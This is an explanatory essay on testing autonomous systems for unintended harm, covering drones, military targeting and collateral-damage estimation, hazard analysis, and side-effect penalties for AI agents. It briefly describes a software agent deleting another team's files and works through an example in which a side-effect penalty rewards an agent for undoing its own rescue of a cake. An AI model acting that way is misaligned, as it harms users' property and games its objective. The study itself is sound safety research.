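# Testing autonomous systems for unintended harm when tests are few

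## What unintended harm is and what a tester has to judge

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, some military drones and programs that run commands on a computer. Such a system can do exactly what its owner asked and hurt somebody in doing so. For example, a delivery drone might reach the right address, hover over a clear patch of lawn and lower a parcel on a line at the proper speed. As the parcel comes down, a neighbour walks across the lawn to fetch a ball, and it lands on her head. Every part of the drone worked, and the company logs a completed delivery.

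Unintended harm is damage that a system causes while pursuing its assigned task and that neither its user nor its designer wanted. Before release, a tester has to judge how often such harm will happen, how bad it will be, and whether the system will detect the danger in time to act differently. But testers can try only a small fraction of the situations the system will encounter in use.

### Misuse, attack and breakdown

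The neighbour could also get hurt because a customer sends the drone to drop a brick on her. That is misuse, because a person intended the injury and used the drone to cause it. An outsider could feed the drone false position signals so that it lowers its parcel over a pavement, which is an attack. Or the line could snap, which is a breakdown.

Testers keep these problems separate because each takes different work to find. Engineers find a weak line by pulling on lines until they break. Security staff try to fool a receiver to see whether it accepts false signals. Neither group would discover the danger to the neighbour with the ball, because in her case nothing breaks and nobody is hostile. Somebody has to think of people like her and run a test with a dummy under the parcel.

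Some cases fit more than one category. If the drone carries on because dirt on the lens hides the neighbour, it makes more sense to count the case as unintended harm than as a breakdown. Lenses get dirty in ordinary use, and a drone that keeps lowering parcels when it cannot see the ground has a design problem.

The US military uses a broader category. Its main policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The directive's definition of "failure" includes coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, enemy hacking and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This is reasonable for a policy, because the department is worried about a weapon striking the wrong thing, whatever the cause. But a tester who used such a broad category would not know which test to run.

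### Collateral damage

The word "unintended" is harder to apply in war, because commanders often foresee harm to bystanders and lawfully go ahead. Collateral damage is incidental injury or damage to people or objects that are not the lawful target of a military attack. The rule of proportionality limits it. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a commander may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States never ratified that protocol but accepts a rule of proportionality as part of the law of war.

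Both sides of the comparison are forecasts. Lawyers assess the decision on what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time, so a strike may have been lawful even if it killed more people than anyone could have foreseen, and a reckless strike may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody. The rule sets no number of civilian deaths that destroying a bridge, for example, would justify. It also applies only once the target itself is lawful, and no military advantage can justify an attack aimed at civilians.

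Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an "unintended engagement" occurs when US forces strike people or things that the commander or operator had not meant to target. The term also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. (Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when it may shoot, and they can be stricter than the law.) Suppose a commander orders a strike on an ammunition depot. Planners, who have formal methods for estimating collateral damage, expect the wall of a garage next door to collapse, and the commander accepts that. If the wall collapses, people might call the damage unintended in everyday speech because nobody wanted it, but it is within all of those limits and so is not an unintended engagement. If the strike also brought down an occupied house that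 the commander had ordered the force to spare, that would be an unintended engagement.

The directive's term is therefore narrower than ordinary usage, except that it also covers engagements that harm no one. If a weapon destroys an empty truck that nobody had selected, that is an unintended engagement.

Some real cases fit neither sense neatly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that in the early days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school because reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility. The commanders meant to hit a building at that place but did not mean to hit a school, and the definition does not settle which description determines whether the building was an intended target. It is also not clearly a case about an autonomous system, since the reported error was in the data. The case is still useful to testers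 because a trial of whether a weapon hits the point it is given would have shown nothing wrong.

### The "governable" principle and the present state of the directive

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. Under the most relevant principle here, "governable", the department promises to build AI capabilities that fulfil their intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

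A tester can check the off switch by pressing it, including under jamming and in bad weather, and seeing whether the system stops. There is no such obvious test for detecting unintended consequences, because nobody has a complete list of them. The directive doesn't provide a test either. Instead, the Department of Defense tells its officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Testing as a whole has to give "sufficient confidence", but no figure is specified.

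Two provisions are more specific, and the ideas behind both also apply to civilian systems. The first requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. This is a fallback, the safer action a system takes when it detects trouble. In the second, the department defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and explicitly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A test that counted only injuries would rank a delivery drone first if it refused to deliver to any garden, because it would injure nobody.

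A written principle is weak evidence that a given system meets it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

The aim of minimizing failures that lead to unintended engagements dates from the directive's first version, issued in November 2012, according to an FAS summary from that month. The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Arms Control Association's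 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the memorandum as an order to rewrite the directive, which suggests a larger change than an update. On 24 July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the new version should contain, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

No reissued text seems to have become public by early December 2026, though the department could have issued one quietly, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. For now, the January 2023 version is the latest public one.

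An update's effect on the "governable" principle is hard to predict. The White House memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. None of the four definitions requires the system itself to detect unintended consequences, and a person watching a screen could satisfy the one for controllability. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the department will change policy too fast to think through the consequences.

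### Noticing, judging and knowing

The phrase "detect and avoid unintended consequences" covers several things that can go wrong separately. A sensitive situation is one in which the system's normal action would or might cause unintended harm, such as when a person is under the parcel. A tester then has three questions to answer.

- Does the system notice the sensitive situation?
- Does it judge the size of the harm correctly?
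- Can an evaluator know either of these from the tests available?

Here, a drone "notices" a person if its sensors and software register the person and its next action can depend on that. The term doesn't imply awareness. A miss is a failure to notice a sensitive situation, and a false alarm is when the system treats a harmless situation as sensitive.

Once a system has noticed something it could harm, it has to judge the harm. An object under a parcel may be a garden hose, a cat or a toddler. A crude design avoids this judgment by halting for everything, which causes false alarms. If enough parcels go back to the depot because of hoses, the company will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, and it will then miss more real hazards. Weapons cannot avoid the judgment this way, because proportionality requires weighing the amount of expected harm against the military advantage. Software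 might correctly detect three people beside a vehicle and still underestimate how far the fragments will fly. Similarly, a program instructed to free up disk space may register that a folder belongs to another team, wrongly conclude that a backup exists, and delete the files.

The question about the evaluator concerns the evidence rather than the machine. A drone may be excellent even if its tester has no grounds for saying so. Suppose the company runs 200 trials with a dummy standing on a lawn in daylight, and the drone halts every time. This is good evidence that the drone halts for dummies standing still in daylight, but it gives the tester little reason to expect the same for a child who runs out from behind a hedge at dusk. The drone might even have been responding to the dummy's orange jacket.

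The outcome of a trial can mislead testers about whether the drone detected a person. If a gust of wind makes the drone abort just as somebody steps under the parcel, the trial ends without injury even though the drone never detected anyone. If the drone detects a runner but has too little time to stop, the trial ends in contact even though the detection worked. An evaluator who records only "hit" or "no hit" will wrongly conclude that the drone detected the person in the first case and failed to in the second. Testers therefore need to record what the system detected, and when, separately from what happened.

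People who sell or buy these systems often treat an answer to one question as an answer to all three. A figure such as "detects 99 per cent of pedestrians" measures only how often the system notices pedestrians in the images chosen for the test. It doesn't show how the system interprets a pedestrian it has detected, or whether those images resemble the places where the system will work.

### The systems and the vocabulary of testing

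Three kinds of system recur in what follows, and they differ in what a tester can get at.

Weapons and military drones can do the gravest harm and are the hardest to test realistically, because an enemy will adapt and a test can't recreate a war. They are also less autonomous than their reputation suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes most of today's unmanned systems as dependent on a continuous link to a human operator, with a crew of three to six for a single small attack drone. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. The paper is somewhat inconsistent about full autonomy, stating first that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It mainly argues that the definition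 of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs the drones. If that is right, tests should include that software too, because trials of the drone alone would leave out how people or software decide what to strike.

Road vehicles are the most familiar case. The people they may hurt are mostly ordinary road users who aren't hostile to the car, and testers can watch real traffic to learn how they behave.

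Software agents are autonomous systems that use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to act through a computer, for example by running commands or sending email. The unintended harm they do includes deleting the wrong files and writing to the wrong people. A tester can copy an agent's whole environment and run the agent in the copy, which no one can do with a city. But users may ask an agent to do almost anything.

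Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover delivery drones or AI office agents even if the military owned them. Its ideas are still useful for such systems.

Testers of all three share some vocabulary. A scenario is a specified course of events, including the surroundings and other actors, in which they test the system. In one scenario for the drone, a two-kilogram parcel is descending over a lawn at noon on a dry Saturday. It is four metres up when a child runs towards it from behind a hedge along one side of the lawn. The operating domain is the range of places, conditions and tasks for which the makers intend the system. For the drone, it might be private gardens in daylight and light wind, without snow. Even this limited domain contains far more combinations of conditions than anyone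 could test in flight.

Exposure is how often a given kind of sensitive situation arises in use. It depends more on the world than on the drone. For example, it will be higher when delivering to families with small children than to people who are out at work. A simulator is a program that computes how the surroundings and the sensors would respond to what the system does, so the drone's own control software can make thousands of simulated deliveries. How useful these are depends on how well the simulator matches real gardens.

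### The delivery drone in numbers

Suppose the company sets a target for the invented drone of at most one injury per million deliveries, where an injury means that the drone lowers a parcel onto a person who has walked underneath and hurts them. Waiting to see whether the drone meets the target in service would be a poor plan, because a million deliveries would take about two years and nine months at 1,000 a day, and people in the gardens would be exposed to the risk throughout.

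The injury rate splits into three factors:

injuries per delivery = E × M × H

E is the exposure, the chance that somebody walks under the parcel during a delivery. M is the chance that the drone keeps lowering the parcel if somebody does. H is the chance that the person is hurt if the drone keeps lowering it. The target is for the product E × M × H to be at most one in a million.

Suppose E is one in 1,000. In a million deliveries, there will then be 1,000 occasions with a person underneath, and only one of them is allowed to end in injury, so M × H can be at most one in 1,000. If every parcel that keeps coming down hurts someone, the drone can continue the delivery on only one in 1,000 such occasions. If half of the people step aside or are otherwise unhurt, it can continue on two. But if the estimate of E is wrong and someone walks underneath in one delivery in 100, M × H can be at most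 one in 10,000, even though the drone hasn't changed.

M includes cases where the drone carries on because it failed to detect the person, mistook her for a garden chair, or detected her too late. Each factor needs its own evidence. Testers learn about E by watching gardens, about M by flying the drone or simulating it with a person underneath, and about H by lowering parcels onto dummies fitted with sensors. The company would learn almost nothing about any of them from a thousand flawless deliveries to an empty test field.

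## Listing what could be harmed and measuring the harm

The injury equation for the delivery drone covers only one kind of harm, a parcel landing on someone who has walked underneath. The drone could also catch its line on a trampoline, bring down a phone cable or frighten a horse in the next field. Someone has to think of such harms before the company can measure them.

### Working back from the losses

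System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one method for compiling the list. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it and explains it with John Thomas in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). In many older methods, analysts start from a component and work out what would follow if it broke. Leveson instead treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen while every component works, so STPA suits the case of the neighbour and the ball.

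The analysts first list the losses, meaning anything the people affected would be unwilling to lose. For the drone, these might be injury to a person, injury to an animal, damage to property and loss of the parcel. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if the surroundings were bad enough. One hazard is a parcel coming down through a space that somebody is in or could step into before it lands. A child in the garden doesn't count as a hazard because the company can't control whether she is there. It can control only where the parcel is and when it moves.

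Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The flight software commands the rotors and the winch, and a camera and a height sensor send it data. A dispatcher can recall the drone. A manager decides how high the detector's confidence must be before it reports a person. The customer belongs in the diagram too if she confirms in an app that her lawn is clear. Including the manager is useful because an analysis of only cameras and winches would miss the pressure to cut false alarms.

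The analysts then take each command and look for unsafe control actions, which are ways that giving or withholding the command would produce a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four. Here they are for the command to stop the winch:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | A child steps under the parcel and the winch keeps turning |
| The software gives it where it does harm | The parcel stops at head height above a garden path at dusk |
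| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The winch stops after the parcel has reached the child |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The winch restarts once the child leaves the camera's view, though she is still underneath |

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen, because each cause calls for a different test. If the winch keeps turning above a child, the hedge may have hidden her from the camera. The software may have classed her as a garden ornament because she stood still for ten seconds. It may have relied on the customer, who checked the lawn from an upstairs window five minutes earlier. Or the software may have sent the right command to a winch with a wet brake.

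This step sometimes also produces a design requirement. Suppose the drone needs one second to recognise a child and stop the winch, and a child runs at three metres a second. If she runs out from behind something less than three metres from the landing spot just before the parcel reaches head height, the drone cannot stop in time, however good its detector is. It should lower parcels only where it can see at least three metres of open ground in every direction. Testers can check this by pulling a dummy along a rail from behind a hedge.

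STPA does not produce probabilities, and two teams using it can produce different lists. If nobody at the company thinks to include harm to horses as a loss, no later step will add it.

### What a list made in advance cannot contain

Car engineers have terms for what a list of possible harms misses. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs when no part has failed but the design is not good enough for the situation. (ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts.) ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

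For the drone, an empty lawn at noon is known and not hazardous, and a child running out from behind a hedge is known and hazardous. Nobody can give an example of an unknown hazardous scenario in advance, because writing it down makes it known. But suppose that on its 340th trial flight the drone lowers a parcel onto a trampoline, and the parcel bounces over the fence and hits a cyclist. That scenario was hazardous all along, but it was unknown until that flight. Once the engineers have taught the software to avoid trampolines and checked that it does, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous. Many unknown scenarios would do no harm, but the developers cannot tell those from the dangerous ones until they meet them.

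Under the standard, developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level by changing the design or narrowing the operating domain. They also have to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. This is much harder, and the length of the hazard list doesn't show how many hazards are missing. A team that has listed 400 hazards may have been thorough, or it may be working in a dangerous domain with another 4,000 to find. How far trials can settle which is true is a statistical question.

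Some scenarios are missing from a hazard list because they don't exist yet. A year after release, half the street may own robot mowers. Children may discover that the drone hovers for as long as they stand under it and make a game of this, which would raise the exposure E in the injury equation. It is hard to list people's reactions to a machine before they have encountered it. The research organisation CNA (2018) cited an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars but were never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad human driving. We can't learn much about current cars from such an old figure, but a hazard list drawn from traffic law would have left those crashes out.

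### How the US military estimates collateral damage

Armed forces routinely quantify unintended harm before they act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is a public, older version of the American procedure. The next version is classified, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. But a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists the same series of instructions, the same kind of reference tables and a casualty worksheet, so the procedure probably has the same outline.

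Planners must answer five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will there be? Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, or does a higher commander have to decide?

Most of the work turns on a distance, the collateral effects radius. It combines how far a weapon's harmful effects reach with how far the weapon may land from its target. The second part has two sources, error in delivery and error in the target's recorded location. For each, planners use the radius that contains 90 per cent of cases, and they combine the two like this:

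total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

With a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres, the combined error is 10 metres. Planners draw a circle with the full radius around the target. If no civilian object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and they go on to the next of five levels.

Level 1 uses one very large radius, meant to cover almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. Levels 2 and 3 use narrower radii, first for guided weapons in general and then for the weapon and fuse the planners are considering. At level 4, planners specify a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target building, and they consider what the neighbouring buildings are made of. Each successive level gives a finer estimate but also restricts the attackers more, which can raise the risk to the mission and to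 their own troops.

Through level 3, the radius is the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing on open rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform has a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, planners assume that civilians will be indoors, so the threshold is instead less than 1 per cent structural damage from blast.

If the estimate is still high after level 4, planners estimate casualties at level 5. (Some targets go there regardless, such as a factory that serves both the army and civilians.) The worksheet amounts to a product:

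casualties = floor area × fraction affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

If a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot house lies inside the radius, 375 square feet are affected. If the regional table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the affected area holds 1.5 people. The casualty factor has only two possible values, which for a guided weapon are 0.25 if the house lies only in the outer half of the radius and 1 if any of it lies in the inner half. The estimate is therefore either about 0.4 or 1.5 casualties, and moving the aimpoint by a metre could switch it from one to the other.

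In the 2015 version, a level 5 result counted as high if the casualty estimate was above a cut-off in the rules of engagement, and the decision then usually went to more senior officials. The military removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily quoted Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who thought such cut-offs were critical because they force commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable.

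The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the calculation assumes weapons work as designed and excludes secondary explosions, such as a hidden arms cache going off. It also excludes people walking or driving past whose presence planners cannot predict. For the delivery drone, excluding passers-by would mean leaving out the neighbour with the ball. Captain Henry, in *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*, adds that the method was designed for stationary targets and works poorly for moving ones. The instruction allows a faster field version for fleeting targets, but describes it as degraded and riskier.

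Estimates of harm to bystanders have a larger gap. They do not help when the target is misidentified, because the planners have already counted the victims as the enemy. According to a footnote in the instruction, which cites feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target. CNA attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, a helicopter crew who thought they were about to stop an attack instead attacked a convoy of women and children.

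### Whether anyone has checked the estimates

To calibrate a method like this, analysts would compare predicted and actual casualties from past strikes. If 100 strikes each had an estimate of 0.4 casualties, the total should have been about 40. If it was 200, the method underestimates casualties for strikes of that kind.

In 2010 the Joint Staff's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis, called for checking the tools and procedures against real data. In 2018 Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, which Lewis co-wrote, said that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". It added that calibration could also show that the method overestimates harm in some cases, which would give commanders more freedom to act. Around January 2021, Lewis told Defense Daily that nothing had come of these recommendations because nobody in the military was responsible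 for championing them and they had no dedicated funding. Article 36, a British organisation that works on harm from weapons, reported in *Casualty Tracking and the Political Declaration on EWIPA* (2022) that the failure to feed casualty analysis back into the method had been noted as an important flaw, for other NATO states as well as the United States.

The case that critics most often cite is a March 2017 airstrike in Mosul, in which US forces aimed at two snipers and killed more than 100 civilians, but it is a weak test of the formula. Defense Daily reports that planners skipped even the informal estimate because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and the method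 excludes secondary explosions. Better casualty factors would have changed nothing. Planners had more need of data on how often buildings that appear empty are occupied.

The Department of Defense replied, according to Defense Daily, that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis. The 2015 instruction does draw on combat observations as well as weapons tests and computer models. But updating the inputs is different from comparing predicted casualties with actual ones, so the criticism can still be right even if the reply is true. The department may also have made that comparison in secret.

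Calibration would not be easy even with full support. Just Security argues that official casualty counts after strikes tend to be too low, because a video feed may show several dead and miss dozens under the rubble. Analysts who tuned the method to those counts would make it underestimate casualties.

The main reform since then was an August 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. One objective was to improve knowledge of the civilian environment in targeting. The plan also called for a shared data platform where commands would record incidents in a standard format, which a calibration study would need. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found in May that the department had made real progress by February 2025 but had not fully met any of the objectives by the end of September. The platform was on track for first use on 1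 October 2025 until the department ended its funding. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialist staff left or moved to other jobs. The inspectors now rate the targeting objective as "at risk". The under secretary for policy rejected their call for a plan to ensure compliance with the law on civilian casualties and said a review of the policy would finish by the end of 2026.

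No public calibration study seems to have appeared in the 16 years since Sewall and Lewis asked for one. A company that wants to estimate how badly its drone could hurt people can copy the structure of the military method, but the method isn't proof that such estimates are accurate.

### A model that scores attacks on AI systems

The military method covers bombs and shells. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) extends the idea to harm that spreads through computers. The model covers harm to civilians from an attack on an enemy's AI system, for example by planting malware in software that helps enemy commanders make decisions. If a hospital depends on the same servers, the attack could shut the hospital down. Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't estimate the harm that an AI weapon would do.

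The model is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that a computer can reason over. An analyst enters the target, the form of attack and the links to civilian systems, along with the spread, duration, severity and probability of the effects. The model then applies rules to these entries. One rule flags a risk of collateral damage if the attack produces such damage and the target's data-quality score is at most 0.5. Another calls for a way to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe".

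Maathuis and Cools evaluated the model on one invented case, a cyberattack on a decision-support system that shared infrastructure with civilian emergency services. They gave the system a data-quality score of 0.45, and they rated the harm "Severe" with a probability of 0.81. These values triggered both rules, and the suggested remedy was to delay the malware until the civilian systems could be disconnected.

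This shows that the rules work as written and that a reviewer can trace which numbers led to the recommendation. It doesn't show that 0.81 was a good estimate, because the paper supplies that figure itself and has no real outcome to compare it with. The cut-offs would need evidence too. At a probability of 0.74, the second rule would not have applied, even though most people would want to act on a 74 per cent chance of severe harm to emergency services.

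### Measuring side effects without a list

All of these methods depend on people naming the harms. Some machine-learning researchers have tried to do without that by penalising an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The agent's score at each step becomes

score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d is a measure of distance, λ sets how much side effects count, and the baseline is a state to compare with. Nobody has to tell the agent that vases are fragile. Breaking one moves the world away from the baseline, and that costs points.

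Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a distance called relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It measures how much harder it has become to get to other states of the world:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is how reachable x is from s. In a deterministic environment, R is γᵏ if the shortest route takes k steps, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If there is no route, R is 0. An agent that breaks a vase receives a large penalty, because it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

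Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The bars take the absolute value, so the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage agents from acquiring power. Relative reachability penalizes only losses.

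Both need a baseline, and there are three common choices. The simplest is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. If the drone delivers a cake and the customer eats it, the uneaten cake can't be restored, so a drone that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to stop her from eating it.

A second choice is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This choice doesn't penalize the drone for the eaten cake, but it can reward undoing a good result. Suppose a cake is on a lawn, a sprinkler has just come on, and the drone earns 10 points for carrying the cake to the porch. The three states are porch, lawn and ruined. Carrying the cake between lawn and porch takes one step, a cake left on the lawn is ruined one step later, and a ruined cake stays ruined. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1.

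The drone rescues the cake. If it had done nothing, the cake would now be ruined, so "ruined" is the baseline. From the baseline, only the ruined state is reachable, with a value of 1. From the porch, that state is two steps away, with a value of 0.81. The penalty is therefore (1 − 0.81) ÷ 3, or about 0.063, for every step the cake is safe, which totals about 1.27 points over the next 20 steps. If the drone instead carries the cake back to the lawn, the penalty is 0.033 for one step, then zero once the sprinkler ruins the cake and the world matches the baseline. The drone keeps its 10 points either way, so it scores highest by rescuing the cake and then returning it to the lawn to be ruined.

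The third option is to compare each action with doing nothing from that step on. Once the cake is on the porch, doing nothing leaves it there, so the drone receives no penalty for leaving it alone and a penalty of 0.033 for carrying it back. The drone now has no reason to undo the rescue. But 0.033 is a very small penalty for putting a cake under a sprinkler. The cake is ruined one step later, when the drone is doing nothing and receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues deal with such delayed effects by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing after its action. The comparison is then between a ruined cake and one on the porch, and the penalty rises to 0.63. With the simulation added, this option is the best of the three, though it gives an agent no reason to clean up after itself, for example by closing a gate it opened on its way in.

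Most tests of these measures used tiny grid worlds. The largest well-known test is in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli. It applied attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a video game with patterns that grow and collapse by themselves, and found that an agent with a single random extra goal could complete its tasks and avoid many side effects. SafeLife is far more complex than the cake example, but it is still a game on a grid. More recent work has been theoretical. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that see only part of their surroundings as one of five components in a mathematical argument about keeping agents under human control. No use in a delivery robot, a road vehicle or a commercial software agent seems to have been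 published by late 2026.

Nobody can list all the states of a garden, and the relative reachability score depends on how the designers divide them up. If they track every pebble on the drive but record people only as "present" or "absent", scattering gravel will score as more harmful than breaking somebody's arm. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a machine in motion. A drone would fall if it switched off its rotors, so the designers have to count hovering as doing nothing, but a car at motorway speed has no obvious equivalent.

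Testers can still borrow the idea of a baseline. Any statement about how much harm a system did compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and it is better to choose that comparison openly.

### What a usable severity scale needs

A drone that fractures one skull per million deliveries would meet the company's target of at most one injury per million, but a drone that causes ten bruises per million would not. The company could keep the target as a ceiling for all injuries, but it also needs a severity scale so that it can set a stricter limit for serious injuries.

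Measuring how badly people are hurt has the most existing practice to draw on. *A Methodology to Assess Lethality and Collateral Damage for Nonfragmenting Precision-Guided Weapons* (Humphrey, See and Faulkner, 2008) describes the US military's five grades of injury: dead, in imminent danger of death, seriously hurt but not in such danger, in need of hospital care, and not seriously injured. The team had to grade damage to mannequins in tests of a bomb designed to throw few fragments. They counted a mannequin thrown ten feet or more as dead or close to death, and one thrown between five and ten feet as severely injured. Burns were harder to grade because mannequins have no skin, so the team looked at how the explosions marked butchered pigs.

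The drone company will have the same problem with its dummies, which can record the force of a parcel but not a concussion. It will also have to decide how to grade several injuries at once. Humphrey and colleagues used the worst single injury as the overall grade, but admitted that nobody had adequately settled whether several injuries of the same grade amount to a worse one. Their final scores also covered only two of the four ways the bomb could hurt people, because the pressure data were corrupted and flying debris was too unpredictable to score. A grade of "light" in such a test doesn't rule out worse injuries that the team couldn't measure.

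The scale should also record who was harmed. The customer agreed to have a drone in her garden, but her neighbour did not, and a toddler is too young to agree. Dogs, greenhouses and phone lines need their own entries, because there is no agreed way to weigh damage to a greenhouse against a broken wrist.

Whether a harm can be undone deserves its own entry, separate from how bad the harm is at the time. A broken wrist hurts more than a scratched eye, but the wrist will probably heal and the eye may not. For property, it helps to note who can repair the damage, how long that takes and what it costs. Deleting a folder does little harm if it was backed up the night before, but the loss can be serious and permanent if there is no backup.

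Finally, the company has to say what it is comparing the drone with. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons strike the wrong people, and the same comparison works for parcel delivery. Suppose delivery vans injure two people per million deliveries, mostly drivers and other road users. A drone that injures one person per million deliveries would halve the number of injuries compared with vans, but add one compared with making no deliveries. The person it injures may also be a child in a garden whom no van would have endangered.

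A company can combine the harms into a single total by giving each kind a weight, but the separate entries should stay next to the total because it doesn't show which harms occurred. If a death counts as 1,000 bruises, a drone that kills one person and causes no other harm gets the same total as one that causes 1,000 bruises and kills nobody.

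## How much a limited number of tests can show

Suppose the drone company makes 3,000 trial deliveries to real gardens and nobody is hurt. The drone may never hurt anybody, or it may injure someone once in every 10,000 deliveries on average, a hundred times the company's target rate. A drone with that higher rate would still have about a three in four chance of completing 3,000 deliveries without an injury. The trials are stronger evidence against injury rates much higher than that.

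### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an injury in one delivery and n the number of deliveries. If the deliveries are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

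p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n after n independent tests without harm. For the drone, 3,000 harmless deliveries give a bound of one injury per 1,000 deliveries. To reach the target of one in a million, the company needs about 3 million harmless deliveries, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day.

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, n tests without harm would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound. A company that accepts weaker evidence can run fewer tests, because the bound is about 0.7/n at 50 per cent confidence and about 4.6/n at 99 per cent.

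A drone that meets the target can also fail such a trial. One that injures exactly one person per million deliveries has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million deliveries without an injury, and one with half that injury rate has a 22 per cent chance. The company needs about 4.7 million deliveries in total to support the same claim if one injury occurs, and about 6.3 million if two occur.

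The bound also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the 3,000 deliveries went to 30 gardens, 100 to each, and whether the drone hurts someone depends mostly on the garden. Then the company has something closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the bound is nearer one in ten.

### Road deaths and aircraft software

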